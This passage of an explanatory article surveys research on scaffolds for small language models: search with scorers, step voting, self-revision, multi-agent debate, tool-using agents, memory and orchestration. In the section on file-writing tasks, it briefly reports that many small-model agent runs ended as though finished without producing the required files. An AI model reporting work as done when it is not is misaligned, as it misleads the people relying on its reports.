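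The 405-billion-parameter model got no search. When Liu and colleagues gave search to both the small and the large model, the gap depended on the small model's size. Qwen2.5 7B scored almost as high as the 72B model, but the 0.5B model scored 15 points lower than the 72B. The near-tie may partly reflect the test, since every Qwen model with at least 3 billion parameters scored between 87% and 92% with search.

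The scorer can also be much larger than the model it helps, and then the system as a whole is not small. Liu and colleagues used scorers with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters. Replacing a 7-billion-parameter scorer with the 72-billion-parameter one raised Qwen2.5 7B from 88.0% to 91.0% on MATH.

Some scorers were bad enough that searching with them did worse than a simple majority vote. In one example, a solution to a triangle problem used the wrong side as the hypotenuse, and the scorer rated the solution's wrong final answer 0.99 out of 1. *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* (2026) reports that scorers trained on mathematics also tend to fail in other subjects, and that verifiers that write out their judgment transfer better.

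On hard problems, training helped more than search. Qwen2.5 7B solved 11 of the 30 AIME problems with search and the largest scorer. A model of the same size trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model, solved 19 with a single answer to each problem.

The 2026 command-line comparison by Suvarna and colleagues is fairer than any of these. It gave both models 32 tries, and the large model stayed ahead.

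### Voting at every step

Checking only the final answer is wasteful on long tasks, because one early mistake can ruin everything after it. If a task has 100 steps and a model gets each right 99% of the time, it completes the task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If the scaffold runs each step three times and takes a majority vote, the vote fails only when at least two of the three runs are wrong. Each step then succeeds 99.97% of the time, and the whole task about 97% of the time.

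That calculation assumes errors are independent. Suppose instead that the model is right 99.6% of the time on 99 of the steps but only 40% of the time on the last one, because it tends to misread the instructions there. Its average accuracy per step is still 99%. But on the last step the vote is right only 35% of the time, which is worse than a single run, and the whole task succeeds about 35% of the time instead of 97%.

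*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested step-by-step voting on the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests without voting, leading models usually solved the puzzle with up to five or six disks but failed with more.

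Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model without special training in long reasoning. Each call covered a single move. The prompt contained the rules, a strategy, the previous move and the current position, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position. The scaffold kept sampling until one answer was three votes ahead of every other. It discarded badly formatted answers and any longer than 750 tokens, since long answers often meant the model had become confused. Answers over about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for shorter ones.

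The system made all 1,048,575 moves without an error. It needed few votes per move because even a small required lead makes a wrong answer very unlikely to win. If a right answer with probability *p* competes with a single wrong one, and the winner needs a lead of *k* votes, the right answer wins with probability 1/(1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ). With an error rate of 0.3% and *k* = 3, the chance of completing a million steps without a mistake is about 97%. The required lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so longer tasks need few extra votes per step. The method depends on small steps. If each call had to produce many moves, two calls would rarely agree on the whole sequence, and the computation required would grow exponentially with the number of moves per call.

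Errors were not fully independent even in this very uniform task. One move took 18 votes to settle. In the sample answers that Meyerson and colleagues published for it, the model twice read the list of disks on a peg from the wrong end and chose the same illegal move. It wrote down the resulting position differently each time, so the scaffold split the votes for that move between two answers.

The experiment shows that a cheap model can carry out a very long plan reliably, but the researchers supplied the plan. They acknowledge that a short computer program can also solve the puzzle. In a smaller experiment, the model had to break the problem down itself, using votes to choose how to divide it and how to combine the results. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit multiplication in the test and about 95% of the six-digit ones. Few real tasks divide as neatly as multiplication,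 and Meyerson and colleagues do not establish which important ones can be divided this way.

### Revising an answer

A scaffold can show the model its previous attempt and ask for a better one, instead of starting again. Without outside information, this can spoil as many right answers as it fixes wrong ones. Suppose 60% of a model's answers are right, and a round of revision fixes 15% of the wrong ones but spoils 10% of the right ones. Accuracy afterwards is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.15, which is still 60%.

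Snell and colleagues trained their model to revise because they found that simply prompting existing models to do so was ineffective. They expected later models to be better at it, and reasoning models do now learn to check their own steps. For small models, however, *Test-Time Scaling for Small VLMs on Multilingual Visual MCQ* cites several studies that favor independent attempts over self-correction. Sakai and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B how likely its own answers were to be right, and its estimates were slightly worse than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. In the study of code for devices described earlier, a 35-billion-parameter model that had to devise its own checks solved no more tasks than when it answered once. (Having copies of a model criticize each other is a related idea, which the next section covers.)

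Outside feedback changes this, because it lets the scaffold keep an answer that passes and can show the model why a failed one was wrong. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (Tan, 2026) studied one of the strictest kinds of feedback. In formal verification, a programmer writes a precise specification of what a program must do and then proves that the program meets it. Software called a proof checker, here Lean, checks every step of the proof.

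Tan used GPT-5.3 Codex throughout, which is not a small model, so the results compare scaffolds and don't test whether small models can catch up with larger ones. The basic scaffold let the model repair its work up to five times using Lean's error messages. A second added tools for tasks such as searching for useful lemmas and inspecting unfinished proofs. A more elaborate scaffold split proofs into smaller goals and used another model role to diagnose and revise failed attempts. The table gives the number of tasks solved, with the number of model calls in brackets.

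| Tasks | Repair with Lean's feedback | Repair plus tools | Elaborate scaffold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot set, 26 tasks | 12 (159) | 6 (56) | 18 (3,231) |
| VERINA, 187 tasks | 117 (945) | 109 (435) | not run on the full set |
| Dalek-Bench sample, 30 tasks | 3 (142) | 5 (2,102) | 2 (2,084) |

The model had failed every task in the pilot set in an initial run, so solving 12 of them with repair is a real improvement, although some of it may come from the extra tries rather than the feedback. An early version of the more elaborate scaffold, which split up proofs but had no strong repair loop, solved 7 of the 26 tasks, and adding repair raised that to 14.

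Tan concludes that merely giving a model tools can lower its score, because it has more ways to waste effort. That may be right, but the evidence is weak. On the pilot set and VERINA, the runs with tools made less than half as many model calls as the runs without them, so they may have scored lower because the model tried less. The difference in scores on VERINA is also small enough to be due to chance. On Dalek-Bench, which comes from a real cryptography library, the runs with tools made about 15 times as many calls and solved two more tasks.

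Even a proof checker that never accepts a faulty proof can accept a useless program, because it checks the program only against the specification it receives. In a separate experiment, Tan trained open models to write verified programs, and the measured success rate rose from 2.2% to 58.1%. Much of the gain came from weak specifications, some of which a program could satisfy by always returning the same value. After Tan removed the faulty tasks and let the model make several attempts with feedback, training raised the success rate from 9.7% to 31.1%.

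## Debate between copies of a model

When a model revises its own answer, it usually has no new information. Multi-agent debate gives each copy of the model the answers and reasoning of other copies. Du, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*. Several copies first answer a question separately. The scaffold then pastes each copy's response into the prompts of the others and asks for an updated answer. This repeats for a fixed number of rounds, and a majority vote determines the final answer.

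In one example from Du and colleagues, a chest holds 175 diamonds, 35 fewer rubies than diamonds, and twice as many emeralds as rubies, and the copies had to find the total number of gems. One copy made an algebra mistake and answered 225, while another correctly answered 595. After reading the correct solution, the first copy fixed the number of rubies but made a new mistake with the emeralds, and answered 560. After one more round, it answered 595. Du and colleagues also found cases where every copy started out wrong and the group still reached the right answer. Voting on the first answers can't do that, so debate could in principle beat voting.

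(Researchers also use "debate" for a way of overseeing AI, in which models argue in front of a judge who could not easily check the answer alone. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, treats this as a separate purpose, and it has its own evidence.)

Du and colleagues mostly ran three copies of ChatGPT for two rounds of debate. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, a single copy scored 77%, a majority vote among three copies scored 81%, and debate scored 85%. The standard errors were about 4 points, so debate's lead over the vote could easily be chance. Its lead over the vote was larger on arithmetic with two-digit numbers, at 82% to 69%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, debate scored 71% and a single copy 64%, but there was no majority vote for comparison.

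### Debate against a vote of equal size

The vote in that experiment used three answers per question, while the debate used at least six because every copy answered at least twice. More answers can raise a score without any discussion, so a fair comparison gives the vote as many independent answers as the debate produced. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023) made this comparison on GSM8K. Debate did slightly better than a vote over three answers, but clearly worse than a vote that used as many answers as the debate did.

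In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) found that debate between five copies of a model scored lower than a simpler method, a vote over the answers the copies gave before reading each other's. Averaged over seven benchmarks, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 72.1% alone, 73.8% after two rounds of debate, 70.5% after five rounds, and 76.9% with the vote. For Llama 3.1 8B, the figures in the same order were 62.0%, 69.3%, 67.6% and 72.4%.

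Qwen's result, though, depends on one benchmark, simple arithmetic, where the vote scored 99% and two-round debate scored 76%. Over the other six benchmarks, the two methods nearly tied, at 73.2% for the vote and 73.4% for debate. With Llama, the vote stayed about 2.5 points ahead even without arithmetic. When the scores are equal, the vote is still preferable because it needs only the first round of a debate's answers.

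### Why exchange need not raise accuracy

Choi and colleagues explain these results with a mathematical model in which each copy has an urn of colored balls. Each color stands for a possible answer, and the copy picks its answer by drawing a ball at random. When it reads the group's answers, it adds one ball of the matching color for each answer.

Suppose five copies each start with 6 balls for the right answer and 4 for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. Each copy then reads all five answers, including its own, and adds a matching ball for each. On average three answers are right, which gives each copy 9 right balls out of 15, still 60%. The share rises to 73% if all five answers are right and falls to 40% if all five are wrong, but the average over all possible outcomes is 60%. If *pₜ* is a copy's chance of being right after round *t*, then the expected value of *pₜ₊₁* is *pₜ*,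 which makes the process a *martingale*. This result holds when the answers a copy reads come from copies that are, on average, as likely to be right as it is. Identical copies that all read one another meet this condition.

Debate can even make the final vote less accurate. If five independent copies are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68% of the time. But if debate makes all five agree without making any of them more accurate, the majority is right only 60% of the time.

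The argument is weakest in assuming that a copy merely counts answers. If a sound argument persuades more copies than a faulty one, accuracy drifts upward and the theorem no longer applies. Choi and colleagues found that the average accuracy of their copies stayed nearly flat from round to round, as the theorem predicts. To test how much an upward drift would help, they had the scaffold freeze every copy that had reached the right answer. This raised Qwen's average after five rounds from 71% to 83%, but it requires an answer key. A version that needs no answer key, in which copies kept their answers if they agreed with the majority, raised the accuracy of two-round debate from 73% to 76%, still slightly below the plain vote.

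*Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) accepts the urn model and proposes two ways around it. More varied first answers improve the starting odds of a correct answer, and giving more weight to confident answers makes those odds rise during the debate. The second method works only if confident copies are right more often, which was not true of Qwen3-1.7B in Sakai and colleagues' experiment.

### A test on 23 small models

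Ferreira, Liu and Zheng (2026), in *Beyond Symmetric Agents*, compared debate with voting on 23 open models, from 0.6 billion to 109 billion total parameters. In each debate, three copies of a model answered in each of three rounds, producing nine answers. Each vote also used nine answers, generated independently by the same model. The table shows average accuracy on 100 problems per benchmark. CommonsenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

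| Benchmark | One copy | Debate | Vote over nine answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 87.9% | 91.2% | 91.0% |
| MMLU | 69.9% | 76.5% | 76.8% |
| CommonsenseQA | 72.6% | 78.3% | 80.6% |
| Arithmetic | 91.2% | 91.5% | 90.6% |

Debate scored 3.3 points higher than a single copy on GSM8K, 6.6 on MMLU and 5.7 on CommonsenseQA. But debate and voting did not differ significantly on three benchmarks, and voting scored 2.3 points higher on CommonsenseQA.

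The copies changed a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and a right one to a wrong one in 4.0%, so the exchange did better than the neutral process in the urn model. When the first-round majority was wrong, debate overturned it 42.9% of the time in teams of identical copies and 63.7% in teams of different models. But a vote over nine answers avoids many of the wrong majorities that arise among three, so debate mostly corrected errors that did not occur in the larger vote. Almost all the benefit came from the first exchange. In ten mixed teams, accuracy was 84.6% before members read one another's answers, 87.2% after one exchange, and about the same after four.

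Both methods generated about the same number of tokens, but debate processed 3.4 times as many in total and took 1.6 times as long, because each copy had to read the others' responses in every round. *Think More or Read More?* (2026) analyzes the effect of this reading theoretically. If a copy has a fixed token budget and reads *m* tokens from each of *n* − 1 others, it has (*n* − 1) × *m* fewer tokens for its own reasoning. Under that budget, a vote does at least as well as debate unless the reading improves the copy's answers enough to make up for the lost reasoning.

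Technical limits can distort these comparisons. In some of the debates that Ferreira and colleagues ran, the transcript filled the model's context window, the maximum amount of text it can process at once. The copies then returned empty answers, which counted as wrong. This made debate appear 1.8 points worse than voting, but the gap vanished when the researchers enlarged the window. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, a limit on reasoning length cut off many of the independent answers midway, which made debate appear 3.2 points better. With the limit corrected, debate scored 54.3% and voting scored 54.9%.

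Neither debate nor the vote brought the smallest models close to the scores of much larger ones. On MMLU, Qwen3-0.6B scored 54% alone, 56% with debate and 60% with the vote, while Qwen3-14B scored 84% alone.

### When debate makes answers worse

Copies of a model tend to make the same mistakes. If most of them start with the same wrong answer, each copy reads several arguments for it during the debate, and those that started with the right answer may abandon it. Models also tend to go along with what they read. Du and colleagues found their copies "agreeable" and suspected that this came from training models to follow instructions and please human raters. Prompts that made the copies more stubborn led to longer debates and better answers.

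In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) tested teams of three drawn from GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. On CommonsenseQA, all ten combinations scored lower after debating than by voting on their first answers. On MMLU, three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4%. Models changed right answers to wrong ones more often than the reverse, and were most likely to abandon a right answer when no other model on the team shared it. Instructing the models to maximize a payoff for correct answers did not fix this.

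In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) tested whether the content of the other copies' arguments helped. They ran teams of ten copies of a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model under three conditions. In the first, the copies debated, and in the second, each copy revised its answer without seeing the others'. In the third, the scaffold gave each copy reasoning about unrelated problems to read. A vote then chose each team's answer.

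Debate scored below isolated revision in all six pairings of three models and two benchmarks, although the two gaps for Llama could be due to chance. Debate also used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens. On a harder version of GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B scored 58.8% with debate and 63.2% after reading irrelevant reasoning. Ministral-3-8B scored 48.3% with isolated revision and only 20.7% with debate, because copies with a right answer changed it 70% of the time after reading the others. On hard MMLU questions, at least one of Ministral's ten copies had the right answer 81% of the time, but the team chose it only 62% of the time.

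The test was harsh in that the scaffold cut each copy's reasoning to about 140 tokens before passing it on, so the copies often had to judge incomplete arguments. Deference also varies with the question and the model. When Qian had newer models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8-27B, debate opinion questions with no right answer, the models ended with their original choice in over 90% of comparisons.

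### Mixed teams and selective debate

Different models make different mistakes, so a mixed team might avoid shared errors. *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) argues for mixing models. In its experiments, the scaffold sent each call at random to GPT-4o-mini or Llama 3.1 70B, and the mixed debates beat the average score of the two models answering once. However, *PACE* (2026) points out that those results include no comparison with a vote.

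Ferreira and colleagues made that comparison with 80 teams of three different models. Debate averaged 88.4%, and a vote over nine answers from the same three models averaged 89.4%. But debate beat voting by 0.4 points for teams made up only of strong models and, on MMLU, by 2.8 points for five-member teams that included two copies of their weakest model. Mixing models was useful in itself, and some teams of weaker models beat their best member by 10 points or more, but voting provided that benefit at least as well as debate did.

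Asking copies of one model to play different characters is an easier way to add variety, but in the same study it lowered accuracy. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell by 7.3 points with three nearly identical characters and by less with very different ones.

Training may help more. *Learning from Self-Debate* (2026) trained models with 3 billion and 4 billion parameters to use other models' answers, and debate then raised the accuracy of one mixed team by 5 points.

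Another option is to debate only some questions. In *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases*, Hu, Shen and Lakshmipathi (2026) gave two 8-billion-parameter models up to 960 generated tokens per question. Each model could answer once, vote over three answers or hold a debate. Debate was the best method in only one of four pairings of model and benchmark. In that pairing, Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, whose questions require several facts, debate scored 43.7% and the vote scored 40.3%. On GSM8K, the same model scored 60.7% with debate and 83.3% with the vote.

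Always choosing the right method for each MuSiQue question would have given Llama a score of 57.7%, so the methods do solve different questions, but it is hard to know in advance which ones need a debate. Starting a debate only when all three sampled answers differed raised Llama's score to just 45.0%. By Hu and colleagues' counts, debate corrected 47 wrong votes, and in 31 of those cases at least two of the three samples had agreed on the wrong answer, so this rule would not have started a debate. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) instead uses the probabilities the model assigns to its own tokens to decide when to debate, and reports a better balance of accuracy and compute than voting or debating every question.

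The best evidence for debate at equal computing time comes from Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*. They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, and estimated each method's computing time. A single answer scored 64.3%. With up to about 20 times that computing time, a vote reached 68.7% and debate 70.0%. A related method, mixture-of-agents, reached 71.4%. In it, several copies propose answers, further layers of copies combine and improve them, and a final copy writes the result.

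Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so debate's 1.3-point lead over the vote is weak evidence that debate is better. The researchers also compared each method's best result across many settings. Debate and mixture-of-agents have more settings to vary than the vote, which gives them more chances of a lucky high score. Still, mixture-of-agents did well across a range of budgets, and its 2.7-point lead is harder to dismiss.

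The same experiments are discouraging for small models. Llama 3.1 8B scored below 53% with every method, while the 70-billion-parameter model scored 64.3% with a single answer. Compressing both models to save memory may have hurt the smaller one more. When 8-billion-parameter copies wrote and refined the proposals, having the 70-billion-parameter model produce the final answer did not make up for their weakness. That system scored 52.9%, over 11 points less than the large model alone.

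## Tools, memory and divided roles

Copies of a model in a debate can share only information they already have or can work out. Tools can give a model new information, such as the contents of a file, and let it act on other software. Developers call a system an *agent* if its model repeatedly chooses actions and receives their results.

### One cycle of an agent

AppWorld is a benchmark that simulates nine everyday apps, including email, Spotify and the payment service Venmo. Agents control the apps through 457 operations, such as logging in or sending money. Suppose the task is to pay a friend for a concert ticket, and the price is in an email. One cycle has four steps:

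1. The scaffold builds a prompt from the task, the available tools and the record of earlier steps.
2. The model writes an action, here a few lines of code that log in to the email app.
3. The scaffold runs the code, and the app returns a credential, a string of characters that later requests to that app must include.
4. The scaffold adds the code and its result to the record.

In later cycles, the model searches the inbox, reads the price, logs in to Venmo and sends the money. The loop ends when the model marks the task finished or the budget runs out. The model keeps nothing between calls, so the scaffold must resend the record each time. Because the record keeps growing, each cycle takes more compute than the last, and a long task can overflow the context window.

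### Where small models break

*Three Roles, One Model* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-8B on 168 AppWorld tasks. A compressed version of the model failed 163 of them. GPT-4o sorted the failures by main cause, attributing 46 to credentials, 43 to bad planning and 29 to wrong call parameters.

One of these causes often led to the next. The model called an operation without reading its documentation and got the parameters wrong. It then kept guessing instead of looking them up. The failed calls filled the context window until the model lost track of its credentials, so it logged in again, which used even more space.

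Different parts of a scaffold can mend different faults:

| Fault | Repair |
|---|---|
| Lost credentials | A summary of the record that copies credentials exactly |
| Wrong parameters | A separate check against the documentation |
| Malformed calls or invented tool names | Software that corrects the format, or more familiar tool names |
| Loops | A rule that blocks repeated calls |
| Full context | Shorter records, and tool descriptions that load only when needed |
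| Endless reasoning | A cap on reasoning tokens |
| Stopping with nothing done | A check that the required files exist |

Small models often call a tool by a plausible name that isn't on their list. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2025) tested renaming the tools to reduce these errors. The researchers had each model name every tool many times from its description, then renamed the tool to whatever the answers clustered around. Figlet, for example, became ascii_converter. On a test of choosing the right tool, this cut Llama 3.1 8B's invented names by 80%. On τ-Bench, where an agent has to complete whole tasks for a shop's customers, invented names fell only from 115 to 98, and the model's success rate rose from 9.7% to 11.1%.

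With the smallest models, the scaffold can determine whether an agent produces anything. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* compared five scaffolds on 18 tasks that required the agent to write files, using models with 0.75 billion to 4.7 billion parameters. In 127 of 357 usable runs, the agent produced none of the required files, and 85 of those 127 runs ended normally, as though the work were finished. The share of runs that produced none of these files ranged from 6% with the Mingbird scaffold to 69% with the worst scaffold.

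Mingbird's developers, who ran the study, had designed their scaffold around checks that the work is done. Switching off those checks made no significant difference to the average score at any model size, but removing a rule against repeated calls did make a significant difference. With the smallest model, removing the rule lowered the average score by 0.41 on a scale from 0 to 1, and 8 of the 18 tasks ended with no files.

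### Three roles for one model

McClendon and colleagues used the same Qwen3-8B weights in three roles. The main agent writes each action. A summarizer shortens the record once it passes about 6,000 tokens, but copies credentials and results exactly. A corrector revises the agent's code before it runs. The corrector receives only the code, the relevant documentation and the latest result, because the full record might lead it to repeat earlier mistakes. All three roles ran on one graphics card with 24 GB of memory.

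At full precision, the scaffold raised the model's score on 168 tasks from 5.4% (9 tasks solved) to 8.9% (15 tasks). In AppWorld's original evaluation, DeepSeek-Coder 33B had scored 7.1% (12 tasks) and GPT-4o 48.8% (82 tasks).

The three-task lead over the larger model is not statistically significant, as McClendon and colleagues acknowledge. DeepSeek-Coder's score also dates from 2024, the year before Qwen3-8B came out. Even the rise from 9 tasks to 15 is only about 1.3 standard errors if the two runs are treated as independent, although the compressed version also improved, from 5 tasks to 10. All the tasks that the full-precision system solved, with or without the scaffold, were among the easiest 57 of the 168.

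In the compressed version, failures from wrong parameters fell from 29 to 15, while planning failures rose from 43 to 54. Some tasks that used to fail on a bad call probably got far enough to fail on a bad plan instead. Credential failures barely changed, from 46 to 43, even though the summarizer was meant to prevent them. On the hardest tasks, the corrector sometimes made up credentials because it had no access to the real ones.

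### Four attempts and a memory

*Remember Me, Refine Me* (Cao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) also tested Qwen3-8B on 168 AppWorld tasks. Without any memory system, the model solved 32.9% of them at least once in four attempts. Because it had four attempts at each task, this figure can't be compared with the single-attempt scores of 5.4% and 8.9%.

Cao and colleagues also report an average success rate of 15.0% over the four attempts. McClendon and colleagues attribute the difference from their own 5.4% to the evaluation protocol, but averaging over more attempts does not raise the expected score, so other differences between the setups must matter too. One may be the context window, which McClendon and colleagues cut to 12,000 tokens to fit the full-precision model on their card. The only fair baseline for their scaffold is the model's score in their own setup.

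Cao and colleagues' memory system stores lessons from earlier tasks. The model attempts each of 90 practice tasks eight times, then compares its successes and failures and writes down what made the difference. For each new task, the scaffold adds the five most relevant lessons to the prompt. The memory can stay fixed during the test or keep changing as the agent works. The table gives average success rates on AppWorld.

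| Model | No memory | Fixed memory | Changing memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 15.0% | 17.1% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 22.6% | 25.4% | 34.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 27.2% | 31.5% | 42.0% |

With a changing memory, the 8-billion-parameter model beats the 14-billion-parameter model without one. But the larger models gain more from the same memory, and the gap between the smallest and the largest grows from 12 points to 17. Most of the improvement depends on updating the memory during the test. The system adds lessons only from successful attempts, so it needs information about which attempts succeeded, and that information may not exist in ordinary use.

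*Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) found a similar pattern with written instructions for workplace tasks. After OpenAI's Codex improved the instructions, Qwen3.5-9B's score rose from 14.4% to 18.1%, and the score of the 122-billion-parameter model in the same family rose from 35.7% to 39.5%.

### Fitting the scaffold to the model

In *Honey, I Shrunk the Coding Agent*, itayinbarr describes little-coder, a coding scaffold designed for weak models, unlike most popular scaffolds, which are designed for strong ones. Its file-writing tool can't replace an existing file, so the model has to edit working code. If the model reasons for more than 2,048 tokens, the scaffold stops it and prompts it for an answer. Other parts repair malformed tool calls, break loops and insert short notes on tools and algorithms when they seem relevant.

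On 225 programming exercises in six languages, Qwen3.5-9B solved 45.56% with little-coder and 19.11% with Aider, a standard coding scaffold. The difference is far too large to be due to chance. The model often triggered the safeguards, trying to overwrite an existing file in about 57% of exercises and reaching the reasoning cap about once per exercise.

Little-coder allowed up to 20 turns per exercise, whereas Aider made two model calls. Both scaffolds let the model try again after seeing failed tests, but little-coder ran for about 22 hours in total and Aider for less than 16. Little-coder's developer tested it on one benchmark and did not switch off its parts one at a time, so the results don't show which parts mattered. The post says that little-coder beat several much larger models on Aider's public leaderboard, but those models ran in Aider, not little-coder.

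Small coding models can be very sensitive to the choice of scaffold. *Pairing Matters* (2026) tested three lightweight coding models in six scaffolds, and one model's success rate varied by up to 44 points between scaffolds, according to *Harness Leverage Across Model Size*.

A scaffold can also make a model use far more tokens to complete the same task. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) tested seven scaffolds on one GitHub task. The agent had to find an issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch, commit the change, open a pull request and count the files in a folder. Qwen3.6-27B completed the task in at least one configuration of every scaffold, and 10 of its 12 runs succeeded. The successful runs used between 17,416 and 2,418,828 input tokens, a 139-fold range.

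The most expensive run made 108 tool calls, and its scaffold sent descriptions of 44 GitHub tools with every request. Among successful runs that used only the command line, costs varied about 18-fold. Each configuration ran once in the main experiment, but repeat runs typically differed by a factor of only 1.5, so chance can't explain gaps this big.

The study is better evidence about cost than about ability. The researchers rejected one version of the task as too easy and another as impossible for most agents, and chose one that current agents could do. It required no original programming, and all five models completed it in most of their runs, so the results can't show whether a 27-billion-parameter model is as capable as a larger one.

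### Tools and borrowed ability

In principle, a small model can use a search engine to look up facts it hasn't stored and a code interpreter to do arithmetic. Davidson and colleagues listed large gains from tools, but those gains came from models specially trained to use them. Without such training, a small model may get little from the same tools.

In *ToolOrchestra*, Su, Diao and colleagues (2025) gave models search and code tools, then also let them call larger models, an arrangement they call *orchestration*. The table shows scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many disciplines, and the average cost per question across that exam and a test of factual research.

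| System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, no tools | 3.2% | 0.2 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, search and code | 4.7% | 1.3 cents |
| Qwen3-8B, search, code and other models | 30.6% | 27.6 cents |
| Orchestrator-8B, search, code and other models | 37.1% | 9.2 cents |
| GPT-5, no tools | 23.4% | 6.2 cents |
| GPT-5, search and code | 35.1% | 30.2 cents |

Search and code tools raised Qwen3-8B's score by 1.5 points and GPT-5's by 11.7. A model with search still has to write a good query and judge the results to find a fact, and these questions usually require reasoning too.

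Qwen3-8B's jump to 30.6% came from the other models in the system, including GPT-5, to which it sent much of its work. By ordinary standards, most of that ability belongs to GPT-5. The system as a whole is not small, since it includes what was then a frontier model.

Orchestrator-8B is Qwen3-8B with further training in choosing tools and models, so the scaffold alone doesn't explain its result. It scored 2 points higher than GPT-5 did with search and code, for less than a third of the cost. When the researchers replaced the models it could call with a different group that included Claude Opus 4.1, its score fell to 22.0%, compared with 19.8% for Opus with only search and code. With both groups, it scored about 2 points higher than a leading model from the group did without it. It is mainly skilled at deciding when an expensive model is worth calling.

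An orchestrator also depends on access to the larger models. When it calls GPT-5, OpenAI can refuse the request. Someone who runs an open model on private hardware is therefore no longer independent of outside providers if they add GPT-5 as a tool.

Dividing work among agents also requires ability. *SwarmBench* (2026) tests how well models direct groups of other agents. GPT-5.4 was the best orchestrator on six of eight tasks. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has about 30 billion total parameters, was noticeably weaker at delegating work and combining the results.

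### Programs that write scaffolds

The large gains in Qian and colleagues' study came from strong models that wrote scaffolds for a weaker one. A small model can sometimes write its own scaffold. In *AutoHarness*, Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues (2026) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash write code to block illegal moves in text games, then improve the code over a few rounds of feedback from each game. The finished code prevented every illegal move in 145 games, and Flash outperformed the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro when using it.

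Flash wrote a complete program for each of 16 single-player games to choose the moves. The programs earned a higher average reward than GPT-5.2 at a high reasoning setting and needed no language model during play. This works well for games because their rules are fixed and a program can test a move immediately.

Similar methods help with routine web tasks. In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026), the scaffold gradually turned recurring steps into reusable code, which cut model calls by 76–92%. The smallest model improved the most, probably because it no longer had to work out how to control the browser every time.

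Strong models can benefit as well. *Meta-Harness* (2026) used Claude Code to search for better scaffolds for command-line tasks. The scaffolds it found ranked first among agents built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and beat a hand-built scaffold when both ran on the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6. *SoL-Pi* (2026) warns that studies can overstate such gains when the search and the final test use overlapping tasks, and cites research that found only limited gains on new tasks.

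### How much scaffolding strong models need

If strong models gain little from elaborate scaffolds, a small model with a good scaffold could partly catch up. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take a skilled human. *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's own general-purpose scaffolds with two commercial ones that developers had tuned to their own models.

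METR tested Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and in ReAct, a simple loop that takes an action, reads the result and repeats. It tested GPT-5 in Codex and in Triframe, in which several copies of the model propose actions and others rate them before each step. To see whether the differences could be due to chance, METR repeatedly resampled its results and counted how often each scaffold came out ahead. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, so the results favor neither scaffold. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, which favors Triframe, but the difference is not statistically significant.

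METR first gave Opus 4.5 a budget of 8 million tokens per task, and quadrupling this for Claude Code barely changed the result. Still, Claude Code and Codex are mainly for people who check in on the work, and METR's tasks had no user. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended by offering to do more if the user wanted it. All four scaffolds also provide a working agent loop, so the comparison shows that two strong models did about as well in a simple loop as in a more elaborate one, but not how they would do without a loop.

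Other studies of software repair also suggest that the choice of scaffold affects weaker models more. According to the survey *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6%. The second range covers fewer scaffolds and mixes two models. *Beyond the Model* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that switching from a minimal scaffold to OpenHands, a fuller one, added 13.6 points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet but only 5.5 for a stronger model.

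Training may explain part of this. *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* (2026) suggests that developers now train models to do what scaffolds used to do, such as choosing what to try next, recovering from a failed step and deciding when to stop. In a small experiment on modular arithmetic, *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) found that a model trained to reason at greater length could match and then overtake a model of the same size that used a search scaffold.

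Such training can help small models too. In *Replacing thinking with tool usage enables reasoning in small language models*, Rainone, Bakker and Memisevic (2025) trained models to repair Python code through an editor that ran tests after every change. For models with up to 3 billion parameters, this worked better than answering directly, but training them to reason in ordinary text did not. The improvement required changing the models' weights as well as giving them the editor.

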